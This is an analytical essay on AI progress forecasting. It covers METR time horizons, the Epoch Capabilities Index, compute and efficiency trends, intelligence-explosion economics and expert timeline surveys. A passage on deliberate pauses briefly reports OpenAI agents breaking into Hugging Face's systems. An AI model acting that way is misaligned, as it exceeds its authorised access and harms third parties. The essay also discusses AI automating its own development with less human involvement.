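Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Since ln(0.8/0.2) is 1.39 and log2(960/186) is 2.37, β is about 0.59. For 99% success, ln(0.99/0.01) is 4.60, so the 16-hour task length has to be halved about 7.8 times. On this calculation, a model that has an even chance of completing two days' work is 99% reliable only on tasks that would take a person roughly 4 minutes or less.

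The 4-minute figure is only an illustration, because no one has measured it. METR explains that it doesn't report 99% horizons because doing so would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result. If an error in the instructions makes one task in a hundred impossible, even a perfect model can't score above 99%.

The result is also very sensitive to the inputs. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours, which moves the 99% point to about 10 minutes. The Decoder's figures for Opus 4.5 give a 99% point of 7 seconds, which is hard to believe of a model that can do hours of programming. The 4-minute estimate also falls inside Fithian's flat stretch, where tasks of 4 minutes and 25 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so a model that is 99% reliable at one length may be nearly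 as reliable at the other.

The gap between 50% and 99% success rates matters a good deal for dependence. Suppose an office gives an agent 200 jobs a day. At 50%, someone has to find and repair 100 failures, so the office keeps people who understand the work. At 99%, there are two failures a day, and a manager may decide that nobody needs to check. Failures also build up when one job feeds into the next. A chain of ten steps succeeds 11% of the time if each step is 80% reliable, and 90% of the time if each is 99% reliable.

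Low reliability matters less where mistakes are obvious. If a program can test the answer, the office can reject bad attempts and try again, so an agent that succeeds half the time may still save a lot of labour. METR also notes that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects higher success rates to follow the same trend. If the 99% horizon really were four minutes and doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours in a little over two years. Marcus is right that the 50% chart doesn't establish reliability, but agents may still become reliable on long tasks a few years later than the chart suggests.

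### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons depend on one organisation's tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on many benchmarks, including ones that the oldest or newest models never took. Its statistical model resembles METR's. Each AI model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α. The expected score is:

score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half the marks. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses together, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores it has collected. This puts models on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common. For example, a middling model tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark links an old model tested only on the easy one to a new model tested only on the hard one.

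On this scale, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 167, the latest frontier value, in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. The index rose at about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, so the faster rate has continued, but the public figures don't show a second large acceleration.

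One company's models can start improving faster while the frontier advances at the same pace. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured this on Anthropic's version of the ECI and also learned of several unreleased models. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration is catching up with its rivals. That would explain why the public frontier has advanced steadily, but an index of released models doesn't measure the progress of unreleased ones.

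The drawback of the ECI is that its points have no natural meaning. A hospital or a bank can't tell from a 10-point gain which jobs a model can now do. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. By that rule, a gain of 15 points a year means the time horizon doubles every four months.

The agreement makes the middle estimate of the doubling time more plausible, though not as much as it would if the two measures were independent. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several measures and found it on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that models take without external tools. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so it might have missed a real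 change.

### How quickly hard tests run out

Researchers have had trouble making tests that stay difficult. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Epoch AI had then declared the tier saturated, 14 months after launching it.

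The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43, in a revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty questions may therefore have caused some of the early failures, but they can't account for most of a rise from 5% to nearly 100%.

Scores rose faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments in which the player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules by acting. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

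On the same day, the foundation also tested GPT-6 Astra with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own methods of managing a model's memory, and the model scored 99.9%. A harness is the software around a model that passes it the task, carries out its moves and manages what it remembers. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which it treats as the fair basis for comparing companies. The foundation said it was not claiming that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

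A 37-point difference between two harnesses shows that a score measures a model and its software together. METR's horizons also measure both, because METR chooses a harness to suit each model and adjusts it to remove avoidable failures. Marcus suspects that much of the recent progress comes from such tools rather than from larger models. An office that uses the whole system need not care where its abilities come from, but a forecaster should, because harnesses and models may not keep improving for equally long.

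Abrupt rises on a single test can also give a false impression of acceleration. Under Epoch AI's formula, scores on a benchmark with a large α go from near zero to near full marks over a narrow range of ability, so a small improvement in a model can raise its score sharply. During most of the time that models took to reach high scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the ECI rose from 150 to 167, close to its usual rate. The rise in scores on these two tests is therefore consistent with rapid, steady growth in ability, without a sudden leap.

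### The kinds of work in the tests

METR's tasks come mainly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, where AI companies have tried hard to improve their models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to other benchmarks, including ones for driving a car and operating a computer. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, though the data for many of these benchmarks were less robust than those for software. It expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a model with a horizon of a day in programming might have a horizon of only minutes in another field.

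The tasks are also cleaner than most paid work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* stresses several differences that METR itself has listed. A program can mark every task, none involves dealing with other agents, few require using a scarce resource sparingly, and very few carry a penalty for mistakes. Witkin also thinks that METR timed too few people, from too narrow a group. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers.

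The human times may also make AI seem more capable than it is. METR acknowledges that they are probably too long, because the people it timed knew little about their projects. It compares these people to freelancers, and someone who already knew the code would often finish sooner. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do a day of an established employee's work.

In a January 2026 note, one of the method's main authors similarly complained that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support, although he stands by the core results (METR, 2026). His assessment seems fairer than Witkin's. Because the tasks are unrealistic and the timings unrepresentative, a 12-hour horizon poorly describes what a model could do in an office. These problems affect the estimated growth rate much less, because if all the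 timings were off by the same proportion, every model's horizon would shift by that proportion and the doubling time would stay the same.

The growth rate would mislead only if AI were improving faster on clean tasks than on others. One reason to suspect this is that developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works best when a program can check each answer, as it can in much of mathematics and programming. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results are substantially worse when people judge all of the work than when a program marks it.

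The November 2026 update tried to cover some of what the earlier tasks left out. Newsroom America, drawing on a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two tests of judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, which they did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

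The two tests show that models with a time horizon of about a week on checkable tasks can still fail at open-ended ones. But the tests were done on one occasion, so they can't show how fast judgement is improving, and people who design evaluations are demanding critics of other people's. Models are also improving at messier work. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success on OpenAI's own two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, though this is far below what their time horizons would suggest.

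## Whether rapid progress can continue

Fast growth so far supports premise 1, but premise 2 requires the growth to last until machines match people at most cognitive work. Extending the trend assumes that its causes will continue. So far developers have made progress by adding chips, money and researchers, and they can't increase any of these forever. But AI systems have begun to do part of the research, which might offset these limits or even speed up progress.

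### What developers put in

AI developers use computing power, or "compute", to train models, to run experiments that help them plan the next models, and to run finished models (inference). Progress in training also comes from algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers find ways to reach the same ability with less compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, a company can train a model as capable as last year's with a third of the chips, or use all of them to train a better one.

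*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the published growth rates. In the table, "pretraining" is the long first stage of training, when a language model learns to predict text.

| Input | Growth per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of notable models | 4 to 5 times | trend since 2010 |
| Total AI computing capacity | 3.3 times | doubling every seven months |
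| Algorithmic efficiency, pretraining only | 3 times | 2024 estimate |
| Algorithmic efficiency, all stages | 3.5 or 10 times | 2025 and 2026 estimates |
| Staff at frontier companies | 2 to 3 times | 2023 to 2025 |
| Revenue of AI companies | about 3 times | with outliers such as Anthropic |

Algorithmic efficiency has the widest range of estimates because nobody can observe it directly. Researchers usually take it to be the improvement that extra compute doesn't explain, so errors in compute estimates lead to errors in efficiency estimates. Developers have disclosed little about the compute behind models since 2024. One simple measure of efficiency is the amount of training needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019. That amount fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

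Growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency can roughly account for the measured progress if efficiency triples each year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. From Epoch AI's data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the ECI rises about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold, and the ECI should rise by 6.5 × ln(13.5), or about 17 points. The measured rise has been about 15 or 16 points a year. If efficiency grows tenfold, the same calculation gives 25 points, so either the tenfold estimate is too high or another number in the calculation is wrong.

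If training compute stopped growing, threefold gains in efficiency alone would add about 7 points a year by the same calculation, close to the pace before April 2024. Under Naam's rule that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the horizon would double about every eight months. Going from tasks that take a working week to tasks that take a month requires two doublings, so frontier models would reach month-long tasks in about a year and a half.

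That is probably too optimistic, because efficiency gains depend partly on compute. Cunningham and colleagues discuss work by Gundlach and others, which found that efficiency has improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models. Some improvements seem to help only in large training runs, so a company that stopped building larger models might soon benefit less from its new ideas.

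A shortage of money may slow AI progress before a shortage of ideas does. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that frontier companies are deploying more capital, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Outside investors supply most of it. A company that spends $50 billion a year and triples its budget annually would be spending about $4 trillion after four years, roughly an eighth of today's American economy. Cheaper chips would let companies buy more computing power with the same money, but budgets can't grow several times faster than the economy for decades. Inputs can keep growing at their present rate only for some years. After that, AI would have to bring in enough revenue to pay for its own development, or improve with less.

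### The cost of running models

Developers can also get better results by using more compute when they run a model. Reasoning models use a lot of compute on each answer, and an agent may call its model thousands of times in one task. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of research budgets is spent on running models, but they quote an OpenAI statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

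Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that recent gains on long tasks came partly from using much more compute on each task. If so, the newest abilities may be too expensive for everyday use. Epoch AI has found that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen rapidly, though unequally across tasks. They can both be right, because the best performance available at any time can be expensive even as older abilities get cheaper.

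Suppose a new agent can do a job for $500 that a freelancer does for $400. Nobody would use the agent for that job. But if the price of the same performance fell to a tenth within a year or two, the agent would do the job for $50. Running costs would then delay the use of each new ability but not prevent it. Ord's worry would be more serious if prices stopped falling, because developers couldn't keep extending time horizons by spending more and more.

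### Physical limits, data and deliberate pauses

Chips are getting more efficient, but not fast enough to stop demand for electricity from rising. If they delivered 40% more computation per unit of electricity each year while computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, power demand would still grow about 2.4-fold a year, or 13-fold over three years. Power stations and transmission lines take years to build. Local opposition may also prevent data centres from being built. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that it stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

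Memory is another possible constraint. AI processors need stacks of very fast memory beside them, and three companies make nearly all of it. A shortage would limit the supply of usable AI chips even if processors were plentiful. But shortages of power or memory mostly slow growth in computing capacity, and developers would keep the chips they already have.

Data could run out in some fields but not others. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Reinforcement learning, which lets models learn from their own attempts, is a partial substitute for this data in mathematics and programming. In biology, however, checking an attempt may require a laboratory experiment that takes weeks. A data shortage would therefore widen the gap between AI's abilities in easily checked work and in other work.

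Developers can also choose to slow down. OpenAI did so in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of reinforcement learning and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which OpenAI restarted on 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that OpenAI had since paused training its most capable models.

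These pauses support Brown and Duguid's point that people respond to a technology while it develops. They also show that a short pause changes little. Two weeks is 4% of a year, and GPT-6 Astra still came out in September with an ECI score close to the trend. Each pause followed an incident and covered one company's work, so rivals could continue theirs. To affect a forecast measured in decades, a slowdown would have to last much longer and include most frontier developers.

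### How AI could speed up AI research

The main argument for faster progress is that AI can do the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Chan and colleagues define this as AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They focus on software because a company can use a better model for research almost at once, whereas new chip factories take years to build.

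Economists describe the process with an equation they first used for ordinary research:

dA/dt = A·θ·R^λ·A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, R is research effort and θ is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent λ describes how much a larger research effort helps at a given moment. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

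growth rate = θ·R^λ·A^(−β)

With human researchers, research effort (R) grows only as fast as companies can hire. As efficiency (A) rises, A^(−β) shrinks, so growth slows unless research effort keeps increasing. This matches what has happened in fields such as agriculture and computer hardware, where steady progress has taken more and more researchers.

Now suppose AI does all the research. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Writing R = cA, where c is a constant, gives:

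growth rate = θ·c^λ·A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up only if λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15%. With β at 0.8, each doubling lowers it by about 13%, and progress gradually slows even though machines do all the work. Good's conclusion therefore doesn't follow from automation alone. Ord (2026) derives the same condition in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and notes that the equation describes an explosion of efficiency or labour rather than of intelligence. AI that also became more intelligent might improve faster than the equation predicts.

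Researchers can estimate λ/β from past data because, when growth is steady, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, all above the threshold of 1. If the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, they calculate, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown.

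Cunningham and colleagues use a ratio of 1, because they take both efficiency and research effort to have roughly tripled each year. At that ratio, fully automated research would produce steady exponential growth with no explosion. Both growth rates are uncertain, because efficiency estimates range from threefold to tenfold a year, and research effort includes compute, whose share of the budget companies don't publish.

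### What a compute bottleneck changes

In the equation, research effort grows with the number of AI researchers, but those researchers also need compute for experiments. If a company gains a million AI researchers but no new chips, they may have to wait to run their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) ranks this among the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

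How much the shortage matters depends on how easily thought can replace experiments. Economists often represent this with a formula in which research effort R depends on labour L and experimental compute E:

R = (a·L^ρ + (1 − a)·E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here a sets the relative weight of labour, and ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is above zero, the two are good substitutes, and adding labour can raise research effort without limit. If ρ is below zero, they are complements, and the amount of compute limits research effort. With ρ at −1, a at one half, and L and E both starting at 1, research effort also starts at 1. Unless E rises, R stays below 2 however much labour the company adds.

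Once R is near such a ceiling, it can grow only as fast as experimental compute. The growth rate of efficiency then settles at λ/β times that of compute. Progress continues while companies add chips and fades when they stop, so the feedback loop speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to determine which case applies using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They found that labour and compute are substitutes in their baseline version of the formula, but complements when they account for the growing scale of state-of-the-art models. The answer depends on whether experiments on small models reveal what will work in large ones. Researchers can already extrapolate from small models in some cases. Chan and colleagues think more research could improve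 these methods, but they regard the question as open.

A separate limit is the time needed to go once around the loop, which Ord calls the generation time. He proves that growth can't become infinite by a fixed date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero, however large the improvement in each generation. Frontier training runs can take three months or more. If a generation always took three months and each one tripled efficiency, efficiency would grow 81-fold in a year. That would overwhelm most institutions, but efficiency would remain finite. Companies might shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of training a new one from scratch, though no one knows how far that can go.

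### How strong the loop is now

Most of the evidence about AI's part in AI research comes from companies that sell AI. Every figure in the table except the last is a company's own. Chan and colleagues cite the first two figures, Willison (2026) reproduces the OpenAI spending chart, and Cunningham and colleagues cite the rest.

| Measure | Change | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of approved code at Anthropic | low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |
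| Anthropic's R&D work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August | Anthropic |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | about 8-fold from 2024 to mid-2026 | Anthropic |
| How often Claude beat human researchers at research decisions | 50% for 2025 models to 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI | near $0 in February 2026 to about $600 in late August | OpenAI |
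| Technical workers' own estimates of their productivity gain | 1.4 to 2 times in early 2026 | METR |

The rise from 1% to 26% is the most direct sign that AI has moved from helping researchers to doing their work. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the projects and chose their aims. The other figures are less direct evidence. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress, and OpenAI's spending chart shows how much researchers used rather than what they discovered. Willison guesses that the sharp rise in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

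Cunningham and colleagues used evidence of this kind to test whether the loop can already sustain an acceleration. Their condition is that the product of three numbers must exceed 1. The first is the ratio λ/β, which they set at 1. The second is the ECI's gain of 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency. The third is the increase in research effort that each ECI point brings, which must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

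Cunningham and colleagues based the actual figure on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not yet shown a clear gain from AI. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives about 9% a point. To reach 15%, engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive. The researchers conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though the loops appear to be getting stronger.

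This result is uncertain. The fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. A twofold gain, the top of METR's survey, would mean only about 4% per point. But if λ/β were 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues report, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 8%, and the engineers' figure would already exceed it. The calculation shows that a self-sustaining acceleration is not yet evident, but it doesn't rule out that one has begun.

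A loop below the threshold still makes progress faster. At 9% a point, a 1% gain in efficiency adds enough research effort for a further gain of about 0.59%, which leads to another 0.34%, and so on. These gains, including the first, total about 2.4%. If companies kept adding people and chips at a steady rate, efficiency could eventually grow more than twice as fast as it would without AI's help. With a twofold productivity gain, it would grow about 1.4 times as fast. The pace would rise to a new level and stay there, which may be fast enough for premise 2.

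Measured progress is compatible with AI modestly speeding up its own development. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's models is too uncertain to settle the matter, and Anthropic has not reported a sustained twofold acceleration. Naam's explanation is that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, which could make one company's models improve faster without any feedback from AI research. The best publicly available models have improved steadily.

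That steadiness doesn't rule out self-amplification. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible. In the model, companies that learn from one another can also form a self-amplifying system even if no single company would on its own. Trends in test scores are therefore a late and ambiguous sign of self-amplification, and outsiders would learn more from data on how companies divide their spending and how much AI contributes to each discovery.

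### Easy problems and narrow gains

AI may also speed up the easier part of AI research and then stall. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. The robot saves a lot of labour at first but cannot reach the remaining fruit. Company tests partly fit this picture. Models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they do poorly on complicated debugging. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced staff can complete in hours or days.

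The total gain is limited if AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that step's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before, so efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts in which progress accelerates until a step that AI can't improve uses most of the compute. Progress would accelerate again if models learned to do that step as well.

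They also distinguish the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and the loop needs only the narrow ones. A company's automated engineers could be superb at making models better at programming and mathematics without much improving the models' judgement about a patient or a lawsuit. The gains could spread to other fields if, for instance, the engineers found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. Otherwise, much of premise 2 might not come true even with an explosion in AI research.

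Chan and colleagues accept most of these doubts but still call for urgent preparation. They agree that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are approaching it. They cite tentative extrapolations in which AI completes several-month research projects by mid-2028. The paper has more than 20 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who, as Stan notes, wrote in a personal capacity. Clark (2026) estimated in *Automating AI Research*, published in his newsletter, that there was at least a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

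Pachocki and Clark know far more than outsiders about what happens inside their companies, but they also have an interest in whether people believe the technology is powerful. Their paper's case for an explosion rests mainly on historical estimates of λ/β and on the assumption that companies automate nearly all of the research. The paper gives good reason to take a large acceleration seriously, but it doesn't give a probability that one will happen. Premise 2 doesn't require such a dramatic acceleration.

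### Whether present methods can reach human level

All these arguments would matter less if present methods could never produce human-level AI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks large language models won't lead to it. He says a system that learns mostly by predicting text lacks a working model of the physical world, which people and animals use to foresee the results of their actions. Marcus has long argued that such models are unreliable on problems unlike those in their training data and need to be combined with other methods. In a survey for a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

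The AAAI result is important because its respondents were AI researchers, and most of them didn't work for the companies that sell frontier models. But the question was about scaling up the approaches of the time. A respondent could doubt that larger versions of the same models would lead to AGI and still expect new methods to produce it soon. The survey is therefore evidence that more chips alone won't be enough, but it is much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive.

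Developers have changed their methods considerably since then. Much of the improvement that once came from pretraining now comes from reinforcement learning on checkable problems, long reasoning at run time and software that manages a model's memory. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 have risen steeply, contrary to predictions that language models would stall on research mathematics or novel puzzles.

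It is harder to say whether this refutes LeCun and Marcus. Marcus can reply that much of the recent improvement came from adding tools around the models, which is close to what he recommended. A defender of present methods can answer that developers added those tools without giving up language models, so the obstacle was never fundamental. On that reading, the dispute is partly about what counts as a present method. Whether human-level AI comes from a language model alone or from one combined with other tools matters little to a forecast of dependence, as long as developers can keep adding what is missing.

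Other parts of the objection have held up better. Mathematics problems and on-screen games don't test whether a system can handle objects, so recent scores do little to answer LeCun's point about the physical world. That point has less force if AGI means matching people across most cognitive work, since much of that work happens on a screen. Marcus's complaint about reliability also stands, since no one has measured 99% success on long tasks. And models still do badly where there is no quick way to check an answer, as METR found when it asked them to design evaluations of AI. Current training methods also depend on automatic checks, so progress on such work may continue more slowly than the benchmark charts suggest, unless researchers find another way for models to learn it.

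## When experts expect human-level and superhuman AI

Published forecasts for human-level AI range from the late 2020s to the end of the century. Forecasters disagree about how fast the technology will advance, and they also define "human level" differently. Changing the definition alone can move a forecast by decades.

### What counts as human level

The longest-running survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, defines the two milestones the survey asks about. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines working without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both, respondents are asked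 to ignore work in which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to judge feasibility, not adoption.

Other forecasters use different milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asks about AGI in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Metaculus, a website where anyone can register a forecast, has two questions that define AGI by lists of tests. The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, uses an earlier milestone that it calls the automated coder.

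| Milestone | What the machine must do | Physical work included | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | every task, better than human workers | yes | cheaper than people |
| FAOL | every occupation, better than human workers | yes | cheaper than people |
| AGI in LEAP | in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks | no | at most five times the cost of human labour |
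| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | pass for human in a fairly easy conversation test, do well on language puzzles and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game | no | none |
| General AI (Metaculus) | pass for human in a hard two-hour test, answer exam and programming questions, and assemble a model car | yes | none |
| Automated coder | all of an AI company's programming | no | none |

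A system that did every desk job well but couldn't wire a house would count as AGI under LEAP's definition but not as HLMI. HLMI also requires every task, so a single exception delays it, while LEAP's definition allows failure at up to a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. LEAP's definition is also less strict about cost. Few agencies would pay $200 an hour for a system that does the same work as a $40-an-hour translator, but that system can still count as AGI.

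Forecasters also use the same term for different things. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reports a poll from 2012 and 2013, defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave it a 50% chance by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. A review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), applies this definition to AI Impacts' results, although AI Impacts asked about something much harder. Anyone who relied on the review to compare the two sets of dates would conclude that researchers' expectations had barely changed in a decade.

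### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. It first drew on two conferences, then expanded to six venues in 2023. It conducted the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian financial news site Portfolio (2026) reports the main figures. The table shows the year by which the pooled forecast reaches 50% probability.

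| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The two dates for 2022 come from different publications of the same survey. With either date, the HLMI forecast hardly changed in six years, then moved 12 or 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that period.

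Researchers' expectations for narrower tasks changed much less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 of the same tasks in both years, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and the expected dates came forward by one year on average. For 15 of the 18 tasks that date back to the 2016 survey, the expected date had moved later. Researchers brought the final milestone forward far more than the smaller ones that might lead up to it, which suggests that their mood about AI changed as well as their detailed judgement.

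The dates also depend on how AI Impacts phrases the question. Half the respondents give the years by which they think a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half give the probability that it will be reached within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. If both groups hold the same views, the two methods should produce the same forecast, but in 2023 respondents asked for years reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years, while those asked for probabilities reached it in 34.

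Even before any curve-fitting, the raw answers depend on how the question is asked. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports that when respondents were asked for the year at which the probability reaches 50%, the median answer was 20 years away. When others were asked for the probability at 20 years, the median answer was 30%. AI Impacts combines the two groups, so its headline date falls between two answers that differ by a factor of two.

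To combine them, AI Impacts first fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers. It uses a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters and so can't always pass through three points. Adamczewski tried a more flexible curve and found that it made little difference to the total. AI Impacts then averages everyone's probability for each year:

F(y) = (F1(y) + F2(y) + … + Fn(y)) / n

The headline date for a milestone is the year by which respondents, on average, give it a 50% chance of having arrived. This may differ from the year a typical respondent would choose. Suppose three researchers give 95%, 30% and 25% chances that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive by 2047. The average is 50%, so 2047 becomes the headline date, although two of the three think HLMI will probably take longer.

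This matters most for the forecast of full automation of labor (FAOL). Adamczewski found that one large group of respondents thought FAOL almost impossible by 2080 or 2100, while another thought it almost certain. The 50% date is roughly when the two groups balance out, and few respondents hold a view close to the average. The same method puts the 80% date at 2843, because the average can't pass 80% while more than a fifth of respondents give a probability close to zero.

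Most of the researchers AI Impacts contacts don't reply. The response rate was 15% in 2023. For the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, or 10%. It removed some of those replies because they came from people who had received the invitation by mistake. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently.

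AI Impacts has a fairly good reply to the concern that its respondents were unrepresentative. According to its *FAQ*, the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", people were paid to take part, and 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent loss of power, was also the same among respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines. But that comparison doesn't show that the dates are unbiased. The clearest evidence on dates is that people who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than average and expected HLMI sooner, so a fully representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier year.

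### Why two similar questions give dates 56 years apart

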